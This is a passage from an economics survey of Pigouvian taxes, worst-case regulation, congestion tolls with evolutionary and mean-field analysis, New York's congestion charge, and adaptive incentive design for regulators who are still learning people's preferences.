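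If B is £4 instead, the best response is to cut 1 ton fewer. The price then overshoots by 2 tons, and setting a quantity does better than setting a price by £9. A steep benefit curve describes pollution that becomes dangerous beyond a certain level, where hitting the target matters more than keeping costs down. Uncertainty about the benefit doesn't affect the comparison unless it is related to the cost, because firms don't respond to the size of the benefit or to the regulator's mistakes about it.

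Kang notes two later objections to this approach. The first is that the regulator needs to know a lot, including the slopes of both curves. The second is that the approach allows the regulator strangely few policies. Instead of setting one fixed price, the regulator could pay firms an amount per ton that falls along the benefit curve. Firms would then stop cutting where cost equals benefit, however expensive cutting turned out to be.

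### When only the average harm is known

Kang's own paper, which shares its main title with Weitzman's, reverses both features. The regulator may use any payment schedule, including bans and limits, but knows only how strongly people want the good, which it can estimate from sales, and the average harm per unit, μ. It does not know whether the harm comes from the keenest buyers or from the others. Griffith and colleagues had detailed shopping records and still had to assume this relationship, so regulators probably don't usually know it.

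Let m(θ) be the average harm per unit among people of type θ, and c the cost of producing a unit. For each schedule, the regulator imagines the most damaging m that fits what it knows. It then picks the schedule that does best against this worst case:

maximise, over schedules, the minimum over m of the average of u(q(θ), θ) − c × q(θ) − m(θ) × q(θ).

The answer depends on which of three assumptions the regulator can make about m.

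| What the regulator knows besides the average | Worst case | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The largest buyers do all the harm | A limit on how much anyone may buy |
| Keener buyers tend to do more harm per unit | The same | The same limit |
| Keener buyers tend to do less harm per unit | Everyone does the average harm | A tax of μ on each unit |

In the first two cases, worst-case harm equals μ times the largest quantity that anyone buys, so only reducing that quantity improves the guarantee. Taxing people who buy less would make them worse off without improving the worst case, so the best policy doesn't affect them. The regulator lowers the limit until the loss from lowering it by one more unit, averaged over the whole population, equals μ. In the third case, harm can't be concentrated among the largest buyers. The worst remaining possibility is that harm doesn't vary with demand,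 and the ordinary tax is the right response to that.

An example shows what the regulator gives up for this guarantee. Suppose four people want 2, 4, 8 and 14 drinks a week. Each person's value from drinking a little more, minus its cost, falls steadily by 10p per drink and reaches zero at the amount they want, so someone who wants n drinks gains 5p × n² from having them all. Harm averages 20p a drink across the four people, so if only one of them does harm, that person does 80p a drink. Kang's condition gives a limit of 7 drinks, while a tax of 20p makes everyone drink 2 fewer. Both policies reduce the total from 28 drinks to 20.

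| Who does the harm | Welfare without a policy | With the tax | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the heaviest drinker | £2.80 | £3.60 | £5.90 |
| Everyone equally | £8.40 | £9.20 | £7.50 |
| Only the lightest drinker | £12.40 | £13.20 | £9.90 |

The limit has the best worst case, £5.90 against £3.60. But if everyone does equal harm, the limit is worse than doing nothing, while the tax gains £0.80 in every row. A regulator that cares about improving on the present situation, rather than about the lowest possible welfare, might reasonably choose the tax. Kang acknowledges that the result describes what a regulator with little information would do if it wanted the best guarantee, which is a narrower claim than saying that limits are better than taxes.

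### Vaccines, industries and drinkers

For goods that benefit others, a minimum replaces the limit, and keen and reluctant buyers swap roles. Vaccination is the clearest example, since a person either has the vaccine or doesn't. Kang finds that a regulator who knows nothing about who would spread the disease should either require everyone to be vaccinated or do nothing. A requirement is worthwhile if the average benefit to others at least equals the average loss to the population from vaccinating people who value the vaccine at less than its cost. In the worst case, a subsidy could fail completely, because the few who still refuse might be the ones who infect everybody else.

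If the people who most want a vaccine are also the most likely to spread the disease, the best subsidy is equal to the average benefit. Kang considers this pattern plausible for the HPV and mpox vaccines, which people at high risk have more reason to want. It is less clear for COVID-19, where the people who most wanted the vaccine may have been those who were already avoiding crowds.

Kang also returns to Weitzman's industry and lets the regulator use any payment schedule. If the regulator knows the average benefit of cutting pollution but not how it relates to the cost, the best guarantee comes from requiring a single quantity, set where the expected cost of the last ton cut equals the average benefit. A price does better if cutting tends to be cheap when it is most valuable. The choice between a price and a quantity depends on this relationship rather than on the slopes in Weitzman's comparison.

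For alcohol, keener buyers probably do more harm per drink, which suggests a limit. Kang cites a finding that 8% of American drinkers consume 51% of the drinks. But the worst case behind the limit is extreme, because it assumes that a vanishingly small group does all the harm, with each person doing enormous damage. Even in the most unequal version of the British study, the last drink of someone who has 40 a week does only eight times as much harm as the last drink of someone who has 8.

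Kang shows that the best policy is usually less drastic if the regulator knows the smallest and largest harm that a unit can do. For a beneficial good, it is a subsidy with a high rate up to some quantity and a low rate beyond it. For a harmful good, the same reasoning gives a tax whose rate equals the smallest possible harm up to some quantity and the largest possible harm beyond it. This resembles the charge of £0.10 on the first ten drinks and £1 on the rest.

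Both the limit and the two-rate tax require the regulator to add up each person's purchases. American law already limits each person's monthly purchases of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that can also be used to make methamphetamine. Alcohol would be harder to control this way, because a heavy drinker who reached the limit could ask a friend who hardly drinks to buy the next bottle. A tax on each bottle avoids this problem because it applies no matter who buys it.

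## Road tolls set from traffic alone

The harm from a car depends mostly on the other cars on the road, unlike the harm from a drink, which depends on the drinker. At four in the morning a car delays nobody, but at eight it may delay thousands of people. The regulator here runs a road network and sees only how many cars are on each road. Social welfare is what people's trips are worth to them minus the time they spend travelling. Tolls don't count toward social welfare because they only transfer money.

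### Two roads to the city

In an example that goes back to Pigou, two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The first always takes 60 minutes. The second takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them do. The second road is faster as long as anyone is still on the first, so everybody takes it and travels for 60 minutes.

If a share x takes the second road, the average trip takes

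60x² + 60(1 − x) minutes.

The average travel time is lowest when x is one half. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take 60, for an average of 45. A toll on the second road can produce this split. Drivers keep joining that road until its travel time plus the toll comes to 60 minutes, so if the toll is worth 30 minutes of their time, half of them will use it. If an hour is worth $20 to them, the toll is $10.

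No driver is better off yet. Those on the second road spend 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30 minutes, and those on the first road still spend 60 minutes. The whole gain, an average of 15 minutes per driver, has gone to the regulator as revenue.

### A toll that follows the traffic

The regulator could work out this toll in advance because the first road always takes 60 minutes. Usually the right toll also depends on how many people want to travel and how badly, which the regulator can't see. *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (Sandholm, 2002) studies a regulator in this position that sets prices on routes without asking drivers to report anything.

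Let c(u) be the travel time on a street with u cars. One more car adds its own travel time, c(u), and slows each of the others by c′(u), the slope of the delay function. The driver already bears the first cost. The toll covers the second:

toll = u × c′(u).

The toll is a Pigouvian tax, but the regulator recalculates it as traffic changes, so drivers always pay for the delay they are causing now. In the example, the toll is 60x minutes, or 60 when everybody is on the second road and 30 when half of them are. Each street's toll depends only on the traffic on that street, so an electronic gantry can charge it without any record of where the car came from.

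For example, suppose a trip on a road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. The keenest driver would accept a 70-minute trip, and each further driver would accept a hundredth of a minute less than the one before. Without a toll, 3,000 people drive and the trip takes 40 minutes. With the toll, 2,000 people drive, the trip takes 30 minutes, and the toll is equivalent to 20 minutes of travel. Welfare rises from 45,000 to 60,000 minutes a day.

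Now suppose a large office opens in the city and everyone becomes willing to accept a trip 30 minutes longer than before. The formula raises the toll to 30 minutes, and traffic settles at the new efficient number, 3,000 cars. If the regulator had kept the toll at 20 minutes, 3,500 people would drive. In both cases, the regulator reaches the efficient number without knowing how long a trip anyone would accept.

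The regulator could instead use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, asking drivers what the trip is worth to them and assigning each one a route. Sandholm points out that a driver assigned a longer route may take a shorter one instead. A regulator that sees only traffic totals can't tell who disobeyed.

### Why drivers find the efficient split

Drivers may not reach the efficient split even if it is an equilibrium, because nobody knows which road the others will choose tomorrow. Sandholm therefore assumes only that drivers occasionally switch to an option that currently works better.

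His proof uses potential games. In a potential game, whenever one person switches strategies, a single function, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as that person's payoff. Every switch that benefits the person who makes it therefore raises the potential, and people stop switching when the potential reaches a local maximum.

Road networks have a potential even without tolls, but its peak is in the wrong place. For Pigou's two roads it is

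−[60(1 − x) + 30x²],

which is highest when everybody takes the second road. The toll changes 30x² to 60x². The potential is then exactly the average travel time with a minus sign, so its peak is the efficient split. Drivers who think only of themselves now climb towards the social optimum.

| Share on the second road | Travel time there | Toll | Total | What drivers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 min | 60 min | 120 min | Move to the first road |
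| 75% | 45 min | 45 min | 90 min | Move to the first road |
| 50% | 30 min | 30 min | 60 min | Stay where they are |
| 25% | 15 min | 15 min | 30 min | Move to the second road |

The result depends on several conditions:

- Each further car on a street must add more to the total delay than the one before. Formally, u × c″(u) > −2c′(u). This holds on any road where delay grows in a straight line or faster.
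- Options that pay better must tend to gain users, on average across the population, and people must not all stop adjusting while somebody could still gain.
- The population must be so large that no single driver affects the traffic noticeably.
- Drivers may differ in how much they want to travel, but a minute of delay must cost them all the same.

*Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2004) extends the theory to drivers who also choose when to leave. Early drivers can leave a queue that delays later ones, but not the other way around, so the game without tolls has no potential function and traffic isn't guaranteed to settle. A toll that charges early drivers for all the delay they cause gives the game a potential function, and traffic then settles into an efficient pattern.

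Once traffic has settled, the regulator can stop recalculating the toll and fix it at its current level. Sandholm proves that traffic will then return to the efficient split after a disturbance such as a road closure, as long as demand stays the same. The theory doesn't predict how long traffic takes to settle or recover. Its measure of a toll's success depends only on the final traffic pattern and leaves out the delays drivers suffer before then.

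### More than one stable state

The first condition often fails when one person's choice makes the same choice better for others. For example, a bus route with many passengers can run more often, which makes it more attractive to the next passenger. *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005) shows that the same pricing rule still makes the efficient state an equilibrium, but other equilibria may exist too.

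Sandholm's example is the choice between technical standards. Suppose ten colleagues each use one of two file formats. Format A gives a user a benefit of 2 for every other person who uses it, and format B gives a benefit of 3. If everybody uses A, the total benefit is 180, and if everybody uses B, it is 270. The regulator pays each user an amount equal to the benefit they bring to others. With everybody on A, each person gets 18 from the format and 18 from the regulator, and would lose all 36 by switching to B alone. The first four people to switch would each lose, and only the fifth would gain, so everybody stays on A.

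Sandholm deals with this by assuming that people sometimes make mistakes, and that they make a mistake less often the more it hurts them. Over a long enough period, the group then spends nearly all of its time in the state with the highest total benefit, because that state is the hardest to leave by accident. But the group may take a very long time to reach it. With 1,000 users, about 400 would have to switch at a loss before switching became worthwhile. Sandholm acknowledges that the expected wait can grow exponentially with the size of the population, although it can be much shorter when people mostly interact with their neighbours. The potential wait makes the result a weak basis for policy in a large city.

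### What the regulator must still know

The formula needs the slope of the delay function, which is harder to observe than the delay itself. In the Bureau of Public Roads formula from the Rhône case, delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, so if traffic adds 3 minutes to a trip, the right toll is 4 × 3 = 12 minutes. If delay grew with the square of traffic instead, the right toll for the same 3-minute delay would be only 2 × 3 = 6 minutes.

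Fujishima, Sakai and Takayama estimate these functions by assuming that drivers play a potential game and looking for the travel-time function that makes the drivers' choices most likely. The next case covers a regulator that starts with no reliable estimate and has to learn while it charges.

The regulator also needs to know what time is worth, because drivers pay tolls in dollars. If everyone values time equally, a single dollar value per minute is enough. If drivers value it differently, as a surgeon and a student might, the right toll depends on the sum of what a minute is worth to everyone in the queue, which a count of cars doesn't give. The toll also changes who is in the queue, since people in a hurry are more willing to pay. The regulator must then average over differences it can't observe, as it did with drinkers.

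### From roads to mean field games

Drivers choose from a short list of routes, but the same idea works when people make continuous choices over time, such as how fast to walk through a crowd. *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) studies a population in which each person has a state x, such as a position, and can steer it at a cost. Each person also bears a cost f(x, μ) that depends on their own state and on the mean field μ, the distribution of everyone's states.

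In equilibrium, each person takes the mean field as given. A planner who chose one rule for everybody would take into account that the rule changes the mean field. Both problems lead to a pair of equations, one that follows people's states forward in time and one that works backward from the end to find what a small change of state is worth. The two pairs differ only in that the planner's equations contain an extra term for a person's effect on everyone else. Carmona and colleagues therefore change the individual cost to

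f(x, μ) + λ × (effect of one more person at x on the average cost of the others),

and change the cost at the final moment in the same way. When λ is 1, the equilibrium of the new game is the social optimum of the old one. This requires smooth cost functions and a planner's problem with a single solution. For Pigou's roads the added term is 60x, the same toll as before.

When λ is between 0 and 1, the regulator charges for only part of the harm.

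| λ | Toll | Share on the second road | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 min | 100% | 60 min |
| ¼ | 12 min | 80% | 50.4 min |
| ½ | 20 min | 67% | 46.7 min |
| 1 | 30 min | 50% | 45 min |

Charging for half the harm brings 89% of the gain. Carmona and colleagues prove that if crowding makes a place less attractive, raising λ never increases the average cost, excluding the charge. They also show that, for some types of cost function, the equilibrium shifts smoothly as λ rises. A city could then start with a low toll and raise it in steps without causing sudden jumps in traffic.

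The toll has to stay even after traffic reaches the optimum. If the regulator removed it while traffic was evenly split, anyone on the first road could save 30 minutes by changing roads. Carmona and colleagues define the price of instability as the average amount a person could gain by leaving the optimum. Here it is 15 minutes, because half the drivers could save 30 minutes and the other half would save nothing.

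### New York's flat charge

New York began charging cars to enter the southern part of Manhattan on 5 January 2025. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), by Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, reports that a car with an electronic tag pays $9 a day between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays, and between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. at weekends. The charge is 75% lower overnight. Trucks and buses pay from $14.40 to $21.60. Taxi passengers pay $0.75 a trip and ride-hailing passengers $1.50. The car charge will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

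Sandholm's toll would differ from street to street and change with the traffic. New York's congestion charge is the same on a crowded morning as on a quiet one, and it doesn't depend on how far a car drives inside the zone. Roads outside the zone have no congestion charge.

In the studies described below, about 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone and speeds there rose by 11%, so travel times fell by about 10%. If those figures are typical, a driver delays others by roughly nine tenths of the time they spend driving in the zone. With one person in each car and time worth $20 an hour, the right toll would be about $6 for a commuter who drives 20 minutes and parks, and $90 for a small van making deliveries for five hours. A 15-minute taxi ride should cost an extra $4.50, six times the actual charge. These rough estimates are too low if traffic inside the zone fell by a smaller percentage than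 the number of vehicles entering it.

Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) make the same criticism in more detail. They argue that the scheme burdens people who drive their own cars much more than taxi and ride-hailing passengers or delivery customers. They consider this unfair and ineffective, because private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone.

### What happened to the traffic

The most detailed evidence comes from Google Maps. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) compare New York with a weighted combination of other large American cities to estimate what would have happened without the charge. They estimate that the charge raised speeds in the zone by 11%. The paper's first version, which covered only the first two months, reported an estimate of 15% and gave more detail about other places.

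| Roads or trips, first two months | Change in speed |
|---|---|
| Roads in the zone | +15% |
| Roads outside it where at least 80% of cars used to be heading for the zone | +16% |
| Roads outside it where at most 20% were | +4% |
| Trips into the zone | +8% |
| Trips entirely outside it | +1% |
| Roads in the Bronx | −2.5% |

Before Manhattan's congestion charge began, most economists in one survey were unsure whether it would push traffic onto nearby roads. Outside the Bronx, traffic on those roads seems to have fallen, because people who gave up driving into Manhattan also stopped using the roads that lead there. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, also find little displacement to adjacent areas. They add that standard estimates of the benefits leave out faster emergency responses.

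Removing a car speeds up traffic more where the delay function is steeper, as the theory predicts. In the first two months, traffic density fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but speed rose by over 5 miles an hour more on the bridge.

Other measures of speed conflict. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that fewer vehicles are entering the zone than in the first year, yet the city's speed indicator, based on yellow taxis, has fallen. The state's before-and-after speed figures have risen. Neither speed measure can separate the effect of the charge from everything else that affects traffic. The Google Maps study is designed to do so and is the better guide for judging the policy, although its estimate depends on how well the other cities represent New York.

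Evidence on air quality is mixed. Columbia Climate School's *Study Links NYC Congestion Pricing Policy to Cleaner Air In Lower Manhattan* (2026) reports that fine-particle pollution in the zone fell about 13% more than regional trends and weather would predict, close to the 11% drop in vehicles entering. But Cook and colleagues find little effect, and so does the city's health department. Warren (2026) reports in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* that the department also found no increase in pollution near the highways outside the zone, where opponents had expected one. The main argument for the charge is therefore the time it saves.

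### Who pays, and where the money goes

A common objection is that tolls burden people who have few alternatives. In Pigou's example, nobody loses because the alternative is as good as what drivers had before. Suppose instead that the first road takes 80 minutes. Without a toll, everyone takes the second road and spends 60 minutes. The best toll, now worth 40 minutes, leaves two thirds of drivers on the second road, which then takes 40 minutes.

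| Policy | Average travel time | Cost to each driver, with toll and refund |
|---|---|---|
| No toll | 60 min | 60 min |
| Toll, no refund | 53.3 min | 80 min |
| Toll, revenue shared equally | 53.3 min | 53.3 min |

The toll improves traffic equally whether or not drivers get an equal refund, but they gain with the refund and lose a lot if the revenue does nothing for them. The objection is therefore right about the toll in the second case. An equal refund doesn't weaken the incentive, as with the CO2 tax in the Rhône.

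An equal refund doesn't protect everyone, though. If a minute is worth 50 cents to most drivers, the toll is $20 and the refund $13.33. For a poorer driver, a minute might be worth only 20 cents. If this driver can use the first road, they lose 20 minutes, worth $4 to them, but get the $13.33 refund, so they come out $9.33 ahead. If they can't, they pay the $20 toll, get $13.33 back and save 20 minutes worth $4 to them, so they lose $2.67. To compensate such people directly, the regulator would have to know who they are. It can also spend the toll revenue on giving them an alternative.

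New York has chosen the second course. The transport authority expects the charge to provide about $15 billion for the subway, buses and commuter trains. The spending helps people who use public transport or could switch to it, but does little for drivers who live far from a station.

Leaving the revenue aside, most people who pay the charge probably lose by it, and its main benefit is the time it saves other people. In the first version of their paper, Cook and colleagues calculate that someone who drives into the zone every weekday saves 12.5 hours a year on the way in. At $9 a day, that driver pays about $2,340 a year, or $187 for each hour saved. The trip home is also slightly faster, but few commuters value their time that highly.

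Many of those people pay nothing. In a later revision, Cook and colleagues estimated that drivers as a whole gain at least $14.3 million a week, before counting any use of the revenue. Most of that gain comes from small savings on the very large number of trips outside the zone. In Pigou's example, by contrast, drivers gain nothing until they get the revenue back, because everyone who saves time pays the toll.

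These savings don't seem to favour the rich. Speeds rose by similar amounts in the poorest and richest fifths of neighbourhoods, where the Public Policy Institute (2025) quotes average household incomes of about $44,500 and $182,000. But this comparison leaves out who paid the tolls.

Low-income residents can get half off after their first ten trips each month. Someone who drives in on 22 days then pays $144 instead of $198. Unlike a refund, the discount also lowers the price of each further trip, so it helps people who have to drive, but the toll reduces traffic less.

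Opinion may change once people have lived with a toll. Only 29% of New York residents supported the charge in December 2024. In Stockholm, support rose from 36% before a similar scheme began to 66% a year later.

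## Payments adjusted while the regulator learns

The tolls in the previous case depend on an already estimated delay function. Here the regulator doesn't know how people will respond to a payment, so it sets one, watches what they do and sets another. In the main example, social welfare is what people gain from their own choices minus the harm they cause, and taxes are again only transfers.

### A tax on wood smoke

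Suppose the households in a town burn wood for heat. Burning an amount x is worth x − x²/2 to a household, net of the cost of the wood. The smoke does X²/2 of harm to each household, where X is the average amount burnt. The regulator can measure X and knows how harmful smoke is, but it doesn't know what burning wood is worth to any household.

The marginal externality of burning wood, added up over the whole town, is X, so the tax should equal X. Households burn 1 − p at a tax of p. Each winter, the regulator moves the tax a quarter of the way towards the X it has just measured. It can't simply charge for today's smoke, because people will burn less once they pay the tax.

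| Winter | Tax | Average amount burnt | Welfare per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 | 0.246 |
| Eventually | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The distance from the best tax halves every winter, and the regulator doesn't need to know that people burn 1 − p. If it closed the whole gap each time, the tax would jump from 0 to 1 and everyone would stop burning wood. With no smoke to charge for, the regulator would drop the tax back to 0, and the cycle would repeat forever.

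Habits can also make the tax overshoot. If households move only halfway to their best choice each winter, the quarter-step rule raises the tax to about 0.53 before it comes back down. The regulator is then taxing smoke that households are already giving up.

### Fast people and a slow regulator

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, deal with this by having the regulator adjust more slowly than people do. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, develop the method further. In each round, people move a fraction γ of the way towards a new action, and the regulator sets

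new payment = (1 − β) × old payment + β × externality.

A person's externality is the marginal cost of their action to society minus its marginal cost to them. If the payments stop changing, each one equals that person's externality, like a Pigouvian tax, and the Nash equilibrium is the social optimum.

Both fractions shrink over time, and β shrinks faster. For example, with γ = 1/k^0.6 and β = 1/k in round k, people adjust about 16 times as fast as the regulator by round 1,000. The regulator can therefore treat people as if they had already settled. It doesn't need to know whether they switch to their best option at once or move towards it gradually.

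The payments converge to the optimum under these conditions:

- Each set of payments leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium, which changes smoothly with the payments, and people would reach it if the payments stayed fixed.
- The social cost is strictly convex, so there is only one best outcome.
- Actions and payments stay within bounds.
- The payments would settle at the optimum if people were always in equilibrium.

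The last condition is the hardest to check. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that it holds from any starting point in a class of games where each player's cost depends on their own action and a weighted sum of the others' actions. Each pair of players must influence each other equally, and those influences must not be too strong compared with the effect of a player's own action. For road networks, they prove only local convergence, which requires the tolls to start near the right level.

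On a road, the regulator moves the toll towards the one in Sandholm's formula, so the regulator too needs the slope of the delay function. In general, the regulator also needs each person's marginal private cost at their current action, which is a demanding requirement. The wood tax avoids it because social welfare includes the households' own benefits, so subtracting the private part from the social part leaves only the harm from the smoke.

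A more common approach is to adjust payments in small steps that each reduce the total social cost. Maheshwari and colleagues show how this can fail on two identical roads. Suppose the travel time on each road is 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, and the first road has a toll worth 90 minutes. Everyone takes the second road and travels for 60 minutes, although trips would take only 30 if drivers split evenly. Cutting the toll to 85 changes nobody's route, so the regulator sees no improvement and stops.

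The externality rule doesn't get stuck. The externality is zero on the empty road and 60 minutes on the full one. After a quarter step, the toll is 67.5 minutes on the empty road and 15 minutes on the full one, and one driver in 16 returns to the empty road. Both tolls end up at 30 minutes.

*Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows that a regulator that cares only about what people do can ignore their private costs. The regulator raises the tax on an action in proportion to the action's marginal social cost. If the town wanted X to be 0.5, it would raise the tax whenever X was above 0.5 and lower it whenever X was below. This works because, in the paper's model, higher taxes reduce the taxed actions on balance. The regulator must know a safe range of payments in advance, and it must already have a target. In the wood example, the right target depends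 on what fires are worth to households, which the regulator doesn't know.

Shrinking steps make the tax slow to adjust when people's tastes change. With β = 1/k, a regulator in its hundredth winter closes only 1% of the gap. If a cheap heat pump then came onto the market, the tax would be wrong for decades.

### Losses on the way to the optimum

Convergence alone does not limit how much welfare the regulator loses while it learns. A regulator with full information would set the wood tax at 0.5 in the first winter. Regret is the welfare this regulator would achieve minus the welfare the learning regulator achieves, summed over all winters. Under the quarter-step rule, regret is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0156 + ... = 1/3, so the average per winter tends to zero. A regulator that kept the tax at 0.4 would lose only 0.01 each winter, but after 34 winters its total loss would exceed one third.

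*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) constructs a method for a regulator that estimates people's preferences as it pays them. The method is no-regret, meaning that its average regret tends to zero. The regulator knows which actions it wants and how much it would like to pay for them. It assumes each person's marginal cost is a polynomial in everyone's actions, but it doesn't know the coefficients. In every round it announces a rate for each person, plus a fixed amount, and people play the Nash equilibrium of the resulting game. In the simpler version of the model, the regulator sees their actions exactly but has a noisy record of the rates.

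With full information, the regulator would pay each person a rate equal to their marginal cost at the target action, so that nobody would want to move away from it. Without the coefficients, it proceeds as follows:

1. It checks whether it has enough information about preferences. The amount it requires after t rounds grows like √t × log t.
2. If it has too little, it draws the rates at random, observes the responses and updates its estimates.
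3. If it has enough, it sets the rates that would be right if its estimates were correct.

The regulator discards responses at the edge of a person's range. A household that has already stopped burning wood, for example, can't reveal how it would respond to a higher tax.

Vasileiou and colleagues measure regret as the sum of

(social cost in the round − lowest possible social cost)².

They prove that this sum grows no faster than √t × log t, so its average per round tends to zero. The number of random rounds grows at the same rate. If that number were exactly √t × log t, the regulator would experiment in about 9% of the first 10,000 rounds and 1.4% of the first million.

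Squaring makes the result look stronger than it is, because a loss of 0.1 counts as only 0.01. For the unsquared average loss, the theorem guarantees a decline like t^(−1/4), apart from the logarithm. Halving this bound takes about 16 times as many rounds.

Random variation in people's behaviour is harder to handle than noise in the records. For example, a cold week makes people burn more wood at any tax, so a simple regression gives a biased estimate of their preferences. The regulator can correct this by offering the same random rates three times. It uses one response to check that people are far enough from the edge of their range, and combines the other two so that their independent errors cancel on average. The proven regret rates stay the same, although regret is now measured against an informed regulator that faces the same random variation.

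The experiments are simulations with two or three players. When the players' costs were polynomials, the errors and the average regret fell at about the predicted rates. In a game whose costs involved sines and cosines, the regulator approximated the costs with a polynomial, and the error in its payments never reached zero. The guarantee therefore depends on knowing the correct form of people's preferences, which a real regulator rarely knows.

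### Pollution that builds up

In the wood example, each winter starts afresh, but pollution in a sea lasts, so what a country does this month changes everyone's costs later. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study this kind of problem in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*. Next month's pollution is a linear function of this month's pollution and of each country's efforts to reduce it. A country's costs rise with the square of its effort and with the square of the difference between actual pollution and the level that country wants.

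The regulator knows how pollution spreads, but not how much each country cares about it, what level each wants or what effort costs them. At the start of each season, it announces payments that depend on the pollution level and on each country's effort. The countries then play the Nash equilibrium for that season, and the regulator gets noisy measurements of pollution and effort. Zhang and colleagues judge the regulator by two averages over H seasons:

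average regret = (1/H) × sum of (actual social cost − lowest possible social cost),

average net budget = (1/H) × sum of all payments, with taxes positive and subsidies negative.

A regulator that knew the countries' preferences could make both zero in every season, and Zhang and colleagues derive all the payments of this form that would do so. The learning regulator puts its current estimates into the same formula. It also adds a random amount to each payment, with a size proportional to h^(−γ) in season h, so it keeps experimenting but by smaller amounts over time.

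The regulator needs these random amounts because it stops learning once payments settle down, but they also move the countries away from the optimum. The best compromise depends on n, the number of quantities that describe the state of the environment, such as the pollution levels of n seas. At γ = 1/(4n + 2), the proved bound on average regret falls like H^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the net budget falls like H^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring a very slowly growing factor.

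| Number of seas | Seasons needed to halve the limit on regret | Seasons needed to halve the limit on the net budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times as many | 64 times as many |
| 2 | 32 times as many | 1,024 times as many |
| 3 | 128 times as many | 16,384 times as many |

These are upper limits, and actual performance can be much better. But if a season is a month, as in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the guarantee alone would not reassure a government. The total deficit can also keep growing even as the average budget tends to zero.

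In the simulation, which has three countries, two seas and very little measurement noise, average regret and the average net budget both approached zero when the regulator added random amounts to the taxes. A regulator that used its estimates without adding them stopped learning while its errors were still large. The random amounts were still 81% of their original size after 1,000 seasons, so the regulator would have to justify partly random taxes to the three governments.

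### Payments that leave nobody worse off

Even with a balanced budget, one country could pay every season while another collects. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) require payments to sum to zero at all times and add a participation constraint. Every participant must end up at least as well off as before the scheme, though some may lose along the way. The regulator knows all participants' payoffs but not how quickly each participant responds.

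One part of the payment changes with people's actions and moves the equilibrium. The other part is a lump sum that only divides the gain. At the final equilibrium, person i receives

(i's share of the rise in total payoff) + (i's payoff before the scheme) − (i's new payoff without the payment).

The last two terms return everyone to their original payoff, and the first divides what is left among them. In the wood example, the best tax raises each household's payoff from 0 to 0.25 if the town returns the revenue equally, and the two constraints do not reduce this gain.

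Now suppose the wind blows all the smoke to another town. Without the tax, the households that burn wood get a benefit of 0.5 each. At the social optimum they get only 0.375, even if they receive all the revenue back. Since burning 1 unit is already best for them, no payments among themselves can compensate them for burning less. The constraints therefore rule out any reduction in smoke, and the whole potential gain of 0.25 is lost. If the other town joins the scheme, it gains 0.375 from cleaner air and can pay the households the 0.125 they lose by burning less.

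Yan and colleagues prove more generally that, with three or more participants, the regulator can reach the best outcome among those in which the participants' total payoff is no lower than before. If welfare is the sum of their payoffs, this outcome is the first-best. The constraints can reduce welfare if the regulator also counts harm to outsiders or gives some participants more weight than others. With two participants, the regulator is further restricted because one must receive whatever the other pays.

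In one example from Yan and colleagues, four firms compete on price and the regulator gives their profits different weights. The regulator's preferred outcome is not feasible because it would cut total profit from 4.16 to −0.23. The best feasible outcome raises all four prices by 8% to 30% and leaves each firm's profit after payments unchanged. The firms' customers, who are not part of the scheme or the welfare measure, would pay more, although Yan and colleagues suggest that such a scheme could help control prices without harming companies.

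They also describe an "agent priority paradox", in which giving one participant a large weight can mean that nobody gains, including that participant. The regulator chooses actions that suit the favoured participant until the total payoff falls to its original level. The payments then leave everyone with the payoff they started with. This happens because the welfare measure uses payoffs before the payments. A regulator that weighted payoffs after the payments could maximise the total and give the favoured participant a larger share of the gain.

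The regulator must know people's payoffs for this scheme to work. If people had to report them, they could exaggerate how well off they were before and claim more compensation, much as Erika overstates the value of her piano.

### If people think about next year

All these methods assume that people respond to the current payment and don't try to influence the next one. This is reasonable for the households in the wood example, because one household among thousands barely changes X and so can't change next winter's tax.

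Suppose instead that a single factory burns all the wood, with the same benefit as before, and knows the regulator's rule. If it maximizes each winter's earnings separately, it ends up burning 0.5 at a tax of 0.5 and earns 0.125 after tax. If it always burns one third, the tax settles at one third and it earns 0.167. Welfare falls from 0.25 to 0.222 because the factory burns too little to keep the tax low. A smaller β delays the reward for burning less, which discourages an impatient owner from doing so, but the tax still settles at one third if the factory keeps burning that amount.

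A regulator that estimates preferences can be manipulated in the same way. A country could behave as if reducing pollution were more expensive than it is, in the hope of a larger subsidy. The regulator would then learn false preferences, and the proofs of low regret would no longer apply. Pretending has a downside, as it does for the London cyclist, because the country has to put up with dirtier water in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues don't weigh this downside against the gain, since they assume that countries ignore how their behaviour affects later payments. That assumption is unlikely to hold for three governments that receive a new offer every month.

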